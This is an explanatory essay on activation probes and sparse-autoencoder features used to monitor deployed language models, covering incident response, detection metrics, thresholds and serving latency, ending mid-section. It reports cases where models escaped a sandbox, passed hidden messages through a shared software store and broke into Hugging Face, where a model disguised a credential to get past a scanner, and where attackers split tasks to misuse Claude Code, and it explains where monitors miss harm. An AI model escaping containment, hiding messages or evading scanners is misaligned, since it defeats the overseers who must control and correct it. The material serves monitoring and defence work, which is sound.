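# Monitors that read a model's internal activations, as incident response for deployed AI models

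## What an incident response needs, and what a monitor can read

An activation monitor reads the numbers a language model computes as it turns input into output, and raises an alert when they resemble a pattern its builders have linked to trouble, such as a user preparing a cyberattack or the model cheating on its task. Most monitors read text instead: what the user typed, what the model answered and which commands it issued. Companies that run language models use both kinds to catch incidents, meaning harmful or unauthorised behaviour by a model in use that calls for a response. After an alert, people have to judge whether it is real, stop the harm, find the cause and fix it. Even a good alarm may not provide the information they need for each of these tasks.

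### One incident from signal to review

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an updated version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, none of which OpenAI had intended. OpenAI gave its account of the incident in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the rollout.

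Detection needs a signal that something has changed, as early as possible. OpenAI had a weak one before launch, when some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. But its automated evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. None of the evaluations before launch tracked sycophancy. OpenAI detected the problem from early usage and user feedback over the two days after the rollout, and by Sunday staff could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted.

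Triage is deciding which alerts are real, how serious they are and who must act. It requires examples that a person can look at and some idea of how many people the problem affects. Taking a weekend to respond was perhaps tolerable when the problem was flattery, but it would not be for an intrusion. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives staff 30 minutes to show that a top-priority alert from the company's internal research is false. If they can't, they should pause the activity.

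Containment means stopping further harm before anyone knows the cause. Late on Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model. The rollback took about 24 hours because staff wanted to keep the service stable. To roll back, they only had to know which version to withdraw, and the speed depended on engineering. OpenAI can now halt a model's output in its research clusters within 35 seconds of deciding to, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*.

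Finding the root cause requires a record of what changed and a way to test which change mattered. OpenAI's April update combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to the reward signals, the scores that steer training towards some answers and away from others. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It called this an early assessment and reported no experiment that isolated the effect of any one change.

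A patch is a change to the monitor, the model or the surrounding system that should stop the incident from recurring. OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process, and it committed to blocking launches over bad behaviour even when the metrics look good. The last step, review, covers the decisions people made. OpenAI concluded that it had been wrong to launch because of good results in user tests when its own testers had doubts. The account doesn't describe anyone examining the model's internals at any step.

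### Misuse, unauthorised action and faults

The ChatGPT update was a fault, a change by the operator that made the model worse for a great many users at once. Faults are hard to see in any one conversation. Anthropic had this problem in March and April 2026, when three separate changes degraded Claude Code, its coding agent (an agent is a model that carries out tasks with software tools). Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes one of them, a bug that erased the model's earlier reasoning on every turn of a resumed session instead of only once. Users saw the model forget things and repeat itself. But a healthy model sometimes does both, and the three changes affected different parts of the traffic at different times, so at first Anthropic could not easily tell the complaints from normal variation. Confirming the cause of that one bug took over a week. A fault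 shows up in rates across many conversations, so a monitor that scores conversations one at a time will help only if someone combines the scores and compares them with those from before the change.

Misuse can be obvious from a single exchange, as when a user asks for working ransomware, but capable attackers avoid this. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group, which Anthropic assesses to be sponsored by the Chinese state, that used Claude Code to target roughly thirty organisations and broke into a small number of them. The attackers told the model that it worked for a legitimate security firm doing defensive tests, and they split the operation into small tasks that looked innocent out of context. Many of these tasks would have revealed little individually. The evidence was in how they fitted together, and perhaps in their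 pace, which peaked at several requests per second. After detecting the activity in mid-September 2025, Anthropic spent ten days mapping it, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims. It later improved its classifiers.

Misuse, unlike a fault, also raises the question of who did it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company's investigators work, with attribution as a separate step between investigating the activity and banning the accounts.

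In an unauthorised action, the model does something that neither its user nor its operator asked for. The largest known case comes from an internal evaluation and involved no customer traffic. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the usual safeguards off, when the models escaped their sandbox (a closed test environment) and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The timeline in OpenAI's technical report on the breach shows early detection but failed triage. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious network scanning. Responders traced it to the evaluation, found that the models were using a shared software store as a message board, and advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after the models' heavy use had caused the store to fail, a second alert led responders to find that the models had gained administrator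 control of it. They took it offline and blocked the weaknesses they had found, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July. The models then got out through a different flaw in the same software and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Another alert came on 19 July, and within a day staff had connected it to the breach, which Hugging Face had by then made public. Containment on 20 July included shutting down 311 repositories that had carried the messages and deleting 22 administrator accounts that the models had created.

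Such behaviour is sometimes visible in a single exchange, but not always. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a case from limited internal use in which a scanner blocked a model from sending a login credential. The model split the credential into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them while the program ran. OpenAI concludes that each step can look acceptable when the sequence does not, and it built a monitor that follows the whole run. In this case, though, a single passage would have been enough to reveal the evasion, because the model had written, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

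### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model first turns each token, which is a word or piece of a word, into a list of typically several thousand numbers. The list then passes through layers, often several dozen, and each layer revises it, partly by using information from earlier tokens. The word "bank" starts with the same list in "river bank" and "savings bank" but ends with quite different ones. An activation is the list at one layer for one token. The model uses the last layer's list to compute a probability for every possible next token. The serving software picks one, appends it to the text and starts again. A 60-layer model computes 30,000 activations while writing a 500-token answer, and the software normally discards them as it goes.

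An example shows what different monitors can read. Suppose a user asks a coding assistant for a script that copies a browser's saved passwords to a web address, and says it is for a backup. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and here the model writes in its reasoning that the address has no connection with the user's company. It still delivers a neat script with comments about backups.

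An output classifier checks what the model is about to deliver. Here that is the script, and the classifier has to determine from the code, including its comments, whether this is a backup or a theft. A monitor of written reasoning, usually called "chain of thought", is typically a second language model. It can use the remark about the address, which is the best clue in the exchange, but only because the model wrote it down. Both the classifier and the reasoning monitor are text monitors. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper from researchers at several laboratories and institutes, calls monitoring written reasoning promising but imperfect, and warns that it may be fragile. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) says it is now common to have a language model review an agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both.

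An activation probe is a small classifier trained on labelled examples, say of credential theft and of ordinary programming. Its input is not text but activations from one or more layers, taken while the model reads the request and writes the script, and its output is a score. The score rises if the activations resemble those from the theft examples, regardless of the comments in the script, but it may not change at all if the training examples contained nothing like this request. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) presents a probe of this sort for reward hacking, which is collecting the reward for a task by cheating on it.

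Features come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns, without labels, to break each activation down into a few directions from a very large set. People try to name a direction by looking at the texts in which it is active. On the password request, a feature for login credentials would probably be active, and one for deception might be. Unlike a probe for credential theft, which someone has to decide in advance to build, features can reveal something nobody thought to look for, provided someone has worked out what they represent.

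### Recall, false positives and precision

Suppose an operator runs one of these monitors on 1,000 conversations, 10 of which are harmful. The monitor flags 28 conversations, of which 8 are harmful and 20 are not. Recall is the share of harmful conversations that the monitor flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags, here 20 out of 990, or about 2%. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are harmful, here 8 out of 28, or about 29%.

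The people doing triage notice low precision most directly, because in this example seven in ten of the conversations they open are false alarms. They can't measure recall, since the two harmful conversations that the monitor missed never reach them. Precision also depends on the traffic, so a monitor with the same recall and false positive rate will have lower precision where attackers are rarer.

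### Who can run an activation monitor

Activations exist only in the memory of the machines that run the model, so only whoever serves the model can read them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* distinguishes inference providers, which host and run models, from deployers, which offer models or applications to end users. A company can be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. A hospital that runs an open-weight model (one whose learned numbers can be downloaded) on its own servers can attach any probes it likes. A shop that builds its help desk on a closed model only sends prompts and receives text, so it can run only text monitors. It depends on its provider for activation monitoring and learns of an alert only if the provider passes it on. Some providers also show customers only a summary of the model's written reasoning, which gives the customers' text monitors less to check.

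Even investigators with unusual access may not get this far. After the July breach, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), published on a personal blog, their evidence consisted of about 1,300 transcripts and the models' message board, and METR could not query the model that had done most of the damage. Henry found no occurrence of the word "activation" in METR's 91-page report. Someone at OpenAI may have examined the activations, but neither METR nor OpenAI has reported that anyone did.

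### Legal deadlines

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it (Counsel Stack reproduces the statute's text). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as a law enforcement agency, within 24 hours. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* gives loss of control and malicious misuse as examples of critical safety incidents, a category that presumably excludes a chatbot flattering its users.

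The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, sets tighter deadlines. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), signatories have two days to report after they learn or reasonably suspect that their model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. According to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. However, The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* raises the possibility that Europe's reporting rules do not cover the internal-only model behind most of the July intrusion.

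OpenAI identified the culprit within one day of the alert of 19 July, which was quick by these limits. Anthropic's ten days on the espionage campaign would fit within California's 15-day limit but exceed the Code's five-day limit. The first report need not contain the final answer, since the Code's signatories must keep their reports up to date, as ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes. Both deadlines run from when the company finds out, so the six days between the end of the intrusion and OpenAI's alert would not have counted. In practice, a provider has between two days and two weeks to find a cause that it can put in writing.

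An incident response can use only evidence that still exists. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the European Commission wants providers to log information before anything goes wrong, because the traces that led up to an incident are often scattered or overwritten by the time providers notice it. Activations are an extreme case, because the serving software discards them within moments. A provider that has kept the full text and the exact version of the model can recompute the activations by running the text through the model again. If either is gone, the provider has only whatever scores the monitors saved at the time.

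## How a probe or a feature becomes an alert

A probe's builders have to choose which layers it will read, and published work differs on the choice. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) used a single layer from the middle of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) found that the best layer in OpenAI's GPT-4o was about three quarters of the way through. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) joined the activations from every layer of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 into one long list, and the probe let more attacks through when it used fewer layers. Early layers mostly encode the word itself and the last ones mostly prepare the next word, which may be why the middle does well. Builders can try several layers and keep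 whichever works best on validation data, meaning labelled examples held back from training.

Builders collect activations by running recorded conversations through the model and taking the chosen layer's list of numbers for every token. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained Reflection AI's Iris Cyber Probe on 2.1 billion tokens, with 5,120 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, storing all of them would take about 22 terabytes. The conversations can come from other models, but the activations have to come from the model that the probe will monitor, because the same position in the list means something different in another model. An operator that replaces its model therefore has to retrain its probes, or at least check them again.

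### Labels and training

The labels determine what the probe flags, and the harmless examples matter as much as the attacks. For the Gemini probes, cybersecurity experts supplied attack prompts, such as a request for help breaking into a database, and harmless questions that look similar, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. A probe trained only on attacks and random chat could do well by detecting the topic of security, and would then flag many defenders. Expert labels are expensive, so builders often get labels from another model. Cunningham and colleagues had a classifier built from Claude Sonnet 4 score each exchange, then trained the probe to match those scores.

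The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Suppose an activation had only three numbers, (2.0, −1.0, 0.5), and the probe had weights (1.5, −0.5, −2.0) and a bias of −1.0. The total is 3.0 + 0.5 − 1.0 − 1.0 = 1.5, and the score is the sigmoid of 1.5, which is 0.82. For another token with activation (0.5, 1.0, 0.5), the total is −1.75 and the score is 0.15.

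Training corrects the weights each time the score is wrong. If the token that scored 0.82 came from a harmless conversation, the error is 0.82, and the standard correction subtracts a small multiple of that error times the activation from the weights. With a multiple of 0.1, the weights become roughly (1.34, −0.42, −2.04), the bias becomes −1.08, and the same token now scores 0.73. After many such corrections, the weights point in the direction along which harmful and harmless activations differ most reliably. A probe this simple can work fairly well. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes detected jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model.

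A label on a whole exchange also covers its harmless tokens. Two exchanges might open with the same chemistry question, but only one go on to discuss nerve gas. Ordinary training would push the score for the harmless shared opening towards 0.5, halfway between the two labels. To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues weight each token's error in proportion to e^(s/τ), where s is the token's total before the sigmoid and τ, the temperature, sets how unequal the weights are. With τ at 1 and three tokens whose totals are −3, −3 and 2, the last token gets about 99% of the weight. One convincing passage is then enough in a harmful exchange, so the opening can keep its low score. In a harmless exchange, training mainly lowers the score of the token most likely to cause a false alarm. On about 7,000 recorded attempts to extract information about weapons of mass destruction, this weighting reduced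 the share of attacks that got through. Averaging each token's total with those of its neighbours also reduced it, and using both reduced it most.

### Combining token scores

A probe scores every token, but the operator needs one decision about the conversation. In two invented conversations of 1,000 tokens each, ordinary tokens score −3. In the first, the user asks for a password stealer in a passage of 20 tokens that each score +2. The second is a harmless essay on the history of computer viruses, in which a single word scores +3. Different rules for combining the token scores into a decision give very different results for these two conversations.

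| Rule | Password stealer | Virus essay |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | −2.90 | −2.99 |
| Maximum | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Highest mean of any 10 neighbouring tokens | 2.0 | −2.4 |
| Highest running average | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Fixed-query attention | −0.5 | −2.7 |

The mean dilutes the harmful passage, so the two conversations score almost alike. The maximum picks up the passage but is higher for the essay, because one odd token is enough to raise it. A sliding window requires the high scores to persist. The running average in the table adds half of each new total to half of the previous average. It has nearly the same effect as a window but stores only one number between tokens. Cunningham and colleagues train with a window of 16 tokens, then switch to a running average when the probe is in use because it requires less storage.

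Attention with a fixed query uses two sets of learned weights: one scores each token's importance and the other scores its harmfulness. The result is an average of the harm scores, weighted by importance. The table uses an assumed weighting in which high-scoring tokens count 50 times as much as the others. Because the query stays the same, the software can add each new token to two running totals without going back over the old ones. The other tokens still carry some weight, so if the conversation with the password stealer grew to 100,000 tokens, its result would fall to −2.95. This dilution is one reason probes can fail on very long inputs. Kramár and colleagues therefore apply attention within windows of ten tokens and use the highest window's result.

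Their laboratory tests on prompts written for the purpose show how much the rule matters. In conversations that turned into attacks over several turns, a linear probe with the plain mean missed 63% of the attacks. With the highest running average, it missed only 5% but also flagged 75% of the harmless conversations about security. A probe that used attention within windows missed 26% of the attacks and flagged 11% of the harmless conversations. It also passed activations through a small neural network first, so the difference can't be attributed to the rule alone.

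A recurrent state is a short list of numbers that the probe carries through the conversation and updates at every token. A learned gate, computed from the current token, sets how much of the old state to keep, whereas a running average always keeps the same proportion. When a routine-looking deletion command arrives, the state could in principle still hold a remark from thousands of tokens earlier that a server belongs to someone else. A probe without a state may still have some of this information, because the model mixes information from earlier tokens into each activation. The Iris study tested how much a state adds.

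### Setting a threshold and raising an alert

The threshold is the score above which the monitor raises an alert, and choosing it means deciding whether false alarms or missed attacks are worse. Kramár and colleagues picked the threshold with the lowest weighted error on validation data. They gave false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50 and missed attacks a weight of 5, because attacks are very rare in real traffic. With these weights, a threshold that flags 0.3% of ordinary prompts and misses 10% of attacks is better than one that flags 1% and misses 5%. When they later compared monitors on test data, they gave false alarms on harmless questions about security a weight of only 2. By that measure, their selected probe, which uses attention in windows, had an error of 2.64%, compared with 6.18% for the linear probe with the plain mean and 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act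 as a text monitor.

Other builders fix the false positive rate and accept the resulting recall. Cunningham and colleagues set their probe to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. Whether the rate is counted per chunk or per conversation matters as much as the percentage. The Iris test conversations have about 19 labelled chunks each. If a monitor had an independent 1% chance of flagging each harmless chunk, it would flag about 17% of harmless conversations. Real false alarms tend to cluster in the same conversations, so the true figure would be lower, but an operator that interrupts a session at the first flag still needs to set the threshold using the false positive rate per session.

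When a score crosses the threshold, the serving software can block the answer, steer the model towards a refusal or send the conversation for review. If a flag leads only to review, the threshold can be lower, because a false alarm uses some computing time but doesn't lead to a customer being refused. OpenAI uses review-only flags to monitor its own staff's use of its models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the bottom layer, followed by a reviewing model, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally people. The probe passes up only a score and a position in the text, without a reason for the flag.

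### The Iris Cyber Probe

The Iris Cyber Probe monitors Beam, Reflection AI's 501-billion-parameter model, for signs that it is helping with cyberattacks. The probe reads activations from one layer and compresses each from 5,120 numbers to 64. It uses each token's compressed activation to update a recurrent state of 128 numbers, and a linear probe on that state produces the score. The Iris Cyber Probe has about 350,000 parameters, more than 90% of them in the compression step.

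Alfano and colleagues label parts of a conversation rather than the whole. A language model judge divides each conversation into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. For every chunk, the judge works through a fixed graph of policy questions. If an answer is uncertain, the judge may follow both branches, and it labels the chunk only if all the branches it followed lead to the same verdict. Because a chunk can contain both the monitored model's reasoning and the harmful command that follows, an alert during that reasoning counts as correct.

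The training set had about a million labelled chunks, roughly 234,000 of them harmful, from 52,387 conversations. A little over half of the conversations came from deployment data. The rest came from vendors and from an automated attacker, built by Reflection AI, that could rewind a conversation, change the result of a tool call and try again. Training gave more weight to errors on the highest-scoring tokens, much as in Cunningham and colleagues' method, but it applied the weighting within each chunk and used a temperature of 0.1, which concentrates the weight further.

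On 6,282 recorded conversations that it had not been trained on, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks. Kimi K3, an open-weight language model used as the text monitor, caught 72.7%. Each monitor's thresholds let it flag at most 5% of the benign conversations in the validation set, which were deliberately difficult. That 5% is a test setting, not a production false positive rate. The test set was also far from ordinary traffic, since 45% of its conversations contained harmful chunks. On SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions, the probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 benign sessions at the same setting. Kimi K3 flagged 0.03%, but it scored each session as a whole and used a separate threshold.

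The 20-point gap should also be read with care, because at these thresholds the probe flagged more benign chunks in the test set than Kimi K3 did (10.83% against 7.21%). The probe still led when the researchers compared recall at equal false positive rates. The two were nearly level, at 94.1% and 92.6%, when the test was only whether a monitor had flagged a harmful conversation anywhere, so the probe's advantage at this setting was in finding the harmful part. With thresholds that allowed flags on only 1% of benign validation conversations, the probe also led on whole conversations, 80.2% to 64.9%.

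In one test conversation, which the researchers picked to illustrate the difference, the user presents an attack as routine work. The user talks about "offboarding" a billing system, checks which machines are reachable, and then asks the model to overwrite the database with random bytes so that nobody can recover it. The probe flagged this request, the model's reasoning, and the command the model issued. Kimi K3 gave the request 55 out of 100, below its threshold of 63, and the model's response 50, below its threshold of 73.

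The comparison probably favors the probe somewhat, because the probe was trained on a million of the judge's verdicts and then tested against the same judge's verdicts. Kimi K3 was given the policy in a prompt and applied it to each chunk in a single call. A text monitor fine-tuned on the same labels would have been a stronger baseline.

For someone responding to an incident, timing may matter more than recall. Of the 2,828 harmful conversations, the probe raised its first alert within the first harmful chunk in 1,586 and before that chunk in 279. In another 795 (28%), it raised an alert only after the first harmful request or action had passed. It raised no alert in the remaining 168.

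### Ablations, recorded attacks and limits

Alfano and colleagues also trained other kinds of probe on the same labels. The first column of numbers below summarises recall across all thresholds that flag up to 10% of benign chunks, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The other two columns give results at the 5% setting.

| Monitor | Summary score | Harmful chunks caught | Benign chunks flagged |
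|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (recurrent state) | 0.884 | 93.1% | 10.83% |
| Mamba-2 (another recurrent design) | 0.878 | 93.3% | 12.05% |
| Attention with a new query for each token | 0.871 | 95.5% | 16.01% |
| Small neural network without a state | 0.835 | 83.3% | 8.74% |
| Fixed-query attention | 0.786 | 88.4% | 16.73% |
| Kimi K3 (text) | 0.781 | 72.7% | 7.21% |

A state clearly helps the probe find the harmful chunk. It makes little difference when the probe only has to decide whether a conversation contains any harm. Every probe in the table scored between 0.93 and 0.95 on that task. Fixed-query attention does poorly at finding harmful chunks, probably because it averages over everything so far, so a harmful request keeps raising the score after the model has refused.

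The labels made a larger difference than the architecture. Training the same recurrent design with one label per conversation lowered its summary score for harmful requests from 0.900 to 0.641, not far above chance. Its score for recognising harmful conversations as a whole rose slightly, from 0.947 to 0.958. An operator that only wants to know which conversations to review can therefore use cheap conversation-level labels, but an operator that wants to interrupt the model at the right moment needs labels on chunks of the conversation.

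More training data helped up to the full million chunks, with no clear plateau. The source of the data also mattered. A probe trained only on the automated attacker's conversations scored 0.937 on new conversations of the same kind but 0.698 on deployment and vendor data. Training on a mix of all the sources, with about the same amount of data, raised the score on deployment and vendor data to 0.836 and lowered the score on the attacker's conversations by 0.007. It mattered much less whether tools had really run or a language model had made up their results.

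To test the probe against a determined attacker, the researchers replayed recorded attacks by Shade, an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan. Shade had attacked Beam 15,507 times and succeeded 1,282 times, or 8.27%. The probe flagged 1,171 of the successes before Beam began its answer and another 24 during the answer. It missed the other 87, or 0.56% of all attempts. However, for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours Shade targeted, the probe missed at least one successful attack. Shade also had no feedback from the probe, so the replay can't show what happens when an attacker tries to evade it.

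Text monitors did better than the Iris probe on short, isolated requests. In a test that mixed 1,000 harmful requests with 750 benign questions about cybersecurity, all three language models tested had higher average recall than Iris at false positive rates below 10%. Iris had been trained mostly on long sessions with tools, which may explain the difference.

In harmful conversations, the probe flagged 21.0% of the chunks that the judge had labeled benign, compared with 0.80% in wholly benign conversations. Many of these chunks seemed harmful when the researchers read them, so some of the apparent false alarms may be the judge's mistakes. The study covers users who misuse a model and does not establish whether the probe would work on a model trying to evade it. It also covers only one model and one fixed policy, and detecting any other harm would require new data and a new probe. All of the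 detection results come from recordings, though the researchers also ran the probe inside the software that serves Beam, where it had little effect on speed.

### How sparse autoencoders learn features

A sparse autoencoder learns without labels. Its encoder turns an activation into a strength for each direction in a set, and nearly all of these strengths are zero. Its decoder multiplies each nonzero strength by its direction and adds the results. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder until the sum is close to the original activation.

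Suppose that the autoencoder has learned the directions (0.8, −0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 1), among many others, and gives them strengths of 2.2 and 0.5 for the earlier activation, (2.0, −1.0, 0.5). The decoder's weighted sum is (1.76, −1.32, 0.5). The autoencoder is trained to reduce the squared difference from the original, here about 0.16, while using only a few directions for any one token. A direction is therefore worth learning only if it is useful in many texts, and such directions often match a concept that people recognise.

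This takes a lot of data. Tillman and Mossing trained an autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations from 136 billion tokens of general text and 7.7 billion tokens of chat. The autoencoder had about half a million directions, 64 of them active for each token. Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes collecting 3 billion activations from the model Kimi K2 Thinking in one night.

The simplest way to turn a feature into a detector is to set a threshold on its strength. For example, if people have found that a feature is active in texts about stealing login credentials, the monitor can raise an alert when the feature's strength passes the threshold. This method needs few or no labeled examples, but its accuracy is limited by how closely the feature matches the harm.

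Tillman and Mossing took each feature's highest strength anywhere in the passage, kept the 1,000 features whose averages differed most between positive and negative examples, and trained a linear classifier on those. For detecting harassment, even 10 features came close to the best result when there was plenty of training data. Taking the maximum made sense because a feature is usually zero, so a high maximum means that the concept came up somewhere. Taking the maximum of each raw number in the activations instead did not improve the results, presumably because a single raw number helps represent many unrelated concepts.

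### Whether features beat plain probes

On GPT-4o, the classifier built on features generally did better than a plain linear probe at detecting harassment, violence and false answers to factual questions. It did worse than the probe at telling praise from criticism in film reviews when there were few examples. Tillman and Mossing suspect that the last token already captures a review's sentiment and that the other tokens add noise.

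Their results give only limited support for using features over plain activations. The plain probe read only the last token of each passage, whereas the features came from the whole passage, and the comparison included no probe that used attention to combine tokens. Another method did equally well with plain activations. The researchers asked the model a question about the passage, such as whether it contained violence, and trained the probe on the activations that followed. This requires some extra computing for every passage, but it worked with fewer examples. Features also did poorly under one kind of distribution shift. When the training examples were in English and the test passages were in other languages, the classifier built on features did worse than a plain probe that had been about as good in English. The researchers also report what they call anecdotal evidence that a much smaller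 moderation model, fine-tuned on a larger dataset, matches or slightly outperforms all of these methods.

Tillman and Mossing report that two other groups got more negative results in 2025: Kantamneni and colleagues, and a team at Google DeepMind (Smith and colleagues). Both groups tried features on a wide range of datasets and found that these rarely beat the best method without features. They saw little or no benefit from features unless they took the maximum over tokens. They had some success with attention probes, and they too found that features carried over less well to new kinds of data. So an operator who has labelled examples and only wants to detect a known harm should probably start with a plain probe that combines tokens well.

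Defenders of features can argue that features would help reviewers even if they didn't improve detection. An operator could let a probe raise the alert and have the monitor list the features that were most active where the probe raised it, such as those for login credentials and concealment. The list would give a reviewer some idea of what to look for, and might later help to explain the incident. The feature names need some caution, since a feature may also be active in texts that nobody looked at when they named it.

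The nearest evidence for this reply concerns neurons, which are individual units inside the model and need no autoencoder. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, picked neurons by the texts that activate them and by their effect on the output. These neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled data, but they helped an auditor find behaviours that the researchers had hidden in fine-tuned models. The experiment supports the reply only indirectly, because an auditor can take time over a model in the laboratory, while a reviewer with a live alert may have only minutes.

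## Latency and cost inside the serving system

A monitor prevents harm if its verdict arrives before the harmful text or action goes out, or if the serving software holds that text or action back until the verdict arrives. Probes are often fast enough that the software doesn't need to hold anything back, but many text monitors are slower, so users have to wait.

### From a token to a stopped response

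The model makes one forward pass through all its layers to write each token. A probe on a middle layer can finish its score before the pass ends, since it only processes activations that the model has already computed. If the score is above the threshold, the serving software ends the request instead of starting the next pass.

An output classifier starts later than an activation monitor. The software first turns finished tokens back into text and usually collects a chunk of it, because a single token rarely means much by itself. The classifier then runs its own forward pass, and by then the user may already see the chunk. An operator can prevent this by holding each chunk until the classifier clears it, but that slows every answer, including harmless ones.

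A second language model that reviews an agent's work waits for the agent to finish a step, such as a command and the reasoning that led to it. It then typically takes seconds to read the step, often with some of the earlier conversation, and write a verdict.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to free up disk space, and the agent decides to delete the only backups of a database. The agent writes 50 tokens a second. It reasons for 200 tokens, mentioning the backups at token 150, then writes a 40-token command that ends with the location of the backups, so the command is complete after 4.8 seconds. The output classifier reads only commands and takes 0.1 seconds per 20-token chunk. The reviewing model takes 3 seconds. These timings are invented, and in the table, each monitor is assumed to recognise the problem as soon as it can.

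| Monitor | Can first see the problem | Verdict | If commands run at once | Delay if every command waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe in the same forward pass | 3.0 s | 3.0 s | The agent stops before writing the command | Almost none |
| Output classifier | 4.8 s | 4.9 s | The backups are gone 0.1 s before the verdict | 0.1 s |
| Second language model | 4.8 s | 7.8 s | The backups are gone 3 s before the verdict | 3 s |

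If commands wait for a verdict, all three monitors prevent the loss of the backups. Most of the probe's lead over the classifier comes from its access to the reasoning, and only a little from its speed. A text classifier that read the reasoning in chunks of 20 tokens would have reached its verdict at 3.3 seconds, well before the command was complete. A real probe may also be late, as the Iris Cyber Probe was in over a quarter of the harmful conversations in its test.

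### Inline and asynchronous probes

Research tools for reading activations mostly handle one experiment at a time and have no rule for what to do when a probe is slow. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library that runs probes inside the software that serves a model. The library includes no trained probes, so the operator supplies them and uses a configuration file to set which layers and tokens each probe reads and whether it runs inline or asynchronously.

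An inline probe runs on the same path as the answer, so the software waits for its verdict and can end the request. The delay it adds to each token is roughly

delay = m × (t_copy + t_probe)

where m is the number of activations the probe reads per token, t_copy is the time to copy one of them out of the model, and t_probe is the time to score it. With several probes, the delays add up.

By default, Undercurrent waits for an inline probe to finish, however long it takes. The operator can set a timeout instead, and must then choose what happens when the probe misses it or crashes. The software can either fail open, which lets the answer continue unchecked, or fail closed, which ends the request. Khatri recommends failing open for probes that monitor quality and failing closed for those that monitor safety, where an unchecked answer is worse than a truncated one. A broken probe can become an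 incident under either setting, because failing closed cuts off innocent customers and failing open leaves a period without monitoring. Responders will later need to know which requests fell into that period.

Timeouts can also add up. A probe that read every token and always reached a 250-millisecond limit would add about two minutes to a 500-token answer. Undercurrent has a circuit breaker that logs a warning after five failures in a row and returns the probe to the default setting. But the default has no time limit, so a probe that is slow rather than broken would seem to keep delaying the answer, with no cap on the delay.

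An asynchronous probe receives copies of the activations through a queue and processes them while the model keeps writing. It doesn't slow the answer down, but it can only report what it finds. When the queue is full, the operator can set the software to drop the oldest activations, drop the newest, or make the model wait. Khatri tested these options on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with a deliberately slow probe that took about twice as long per activation as the model took per token. When the software dropped either the oldest or the newest activations, the model kept its normal speed but the probe processed only about half of the 1,008 activations. When the model had to wait, the probe processed all of them, and the median time to finish an answer rose from 3 seconds to 6.

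An operator who chooses to drop activations should therefore record how many each conversation lost. Otherwise, a low score could mean either that the conversation was harmless or that the probe never received the harmful part. Undercurrent counts dropped activations.

### Matching scores to requests

Serving software processes many customers' requests in the same forward pass because this uses the hardware far more efficiently. The model then produces one table of activations with a row for each token, which mixes rows from different customers' requests. The order of the rows changes between passes as requests arrive and finish, and the software may split a long prompt across several passes.

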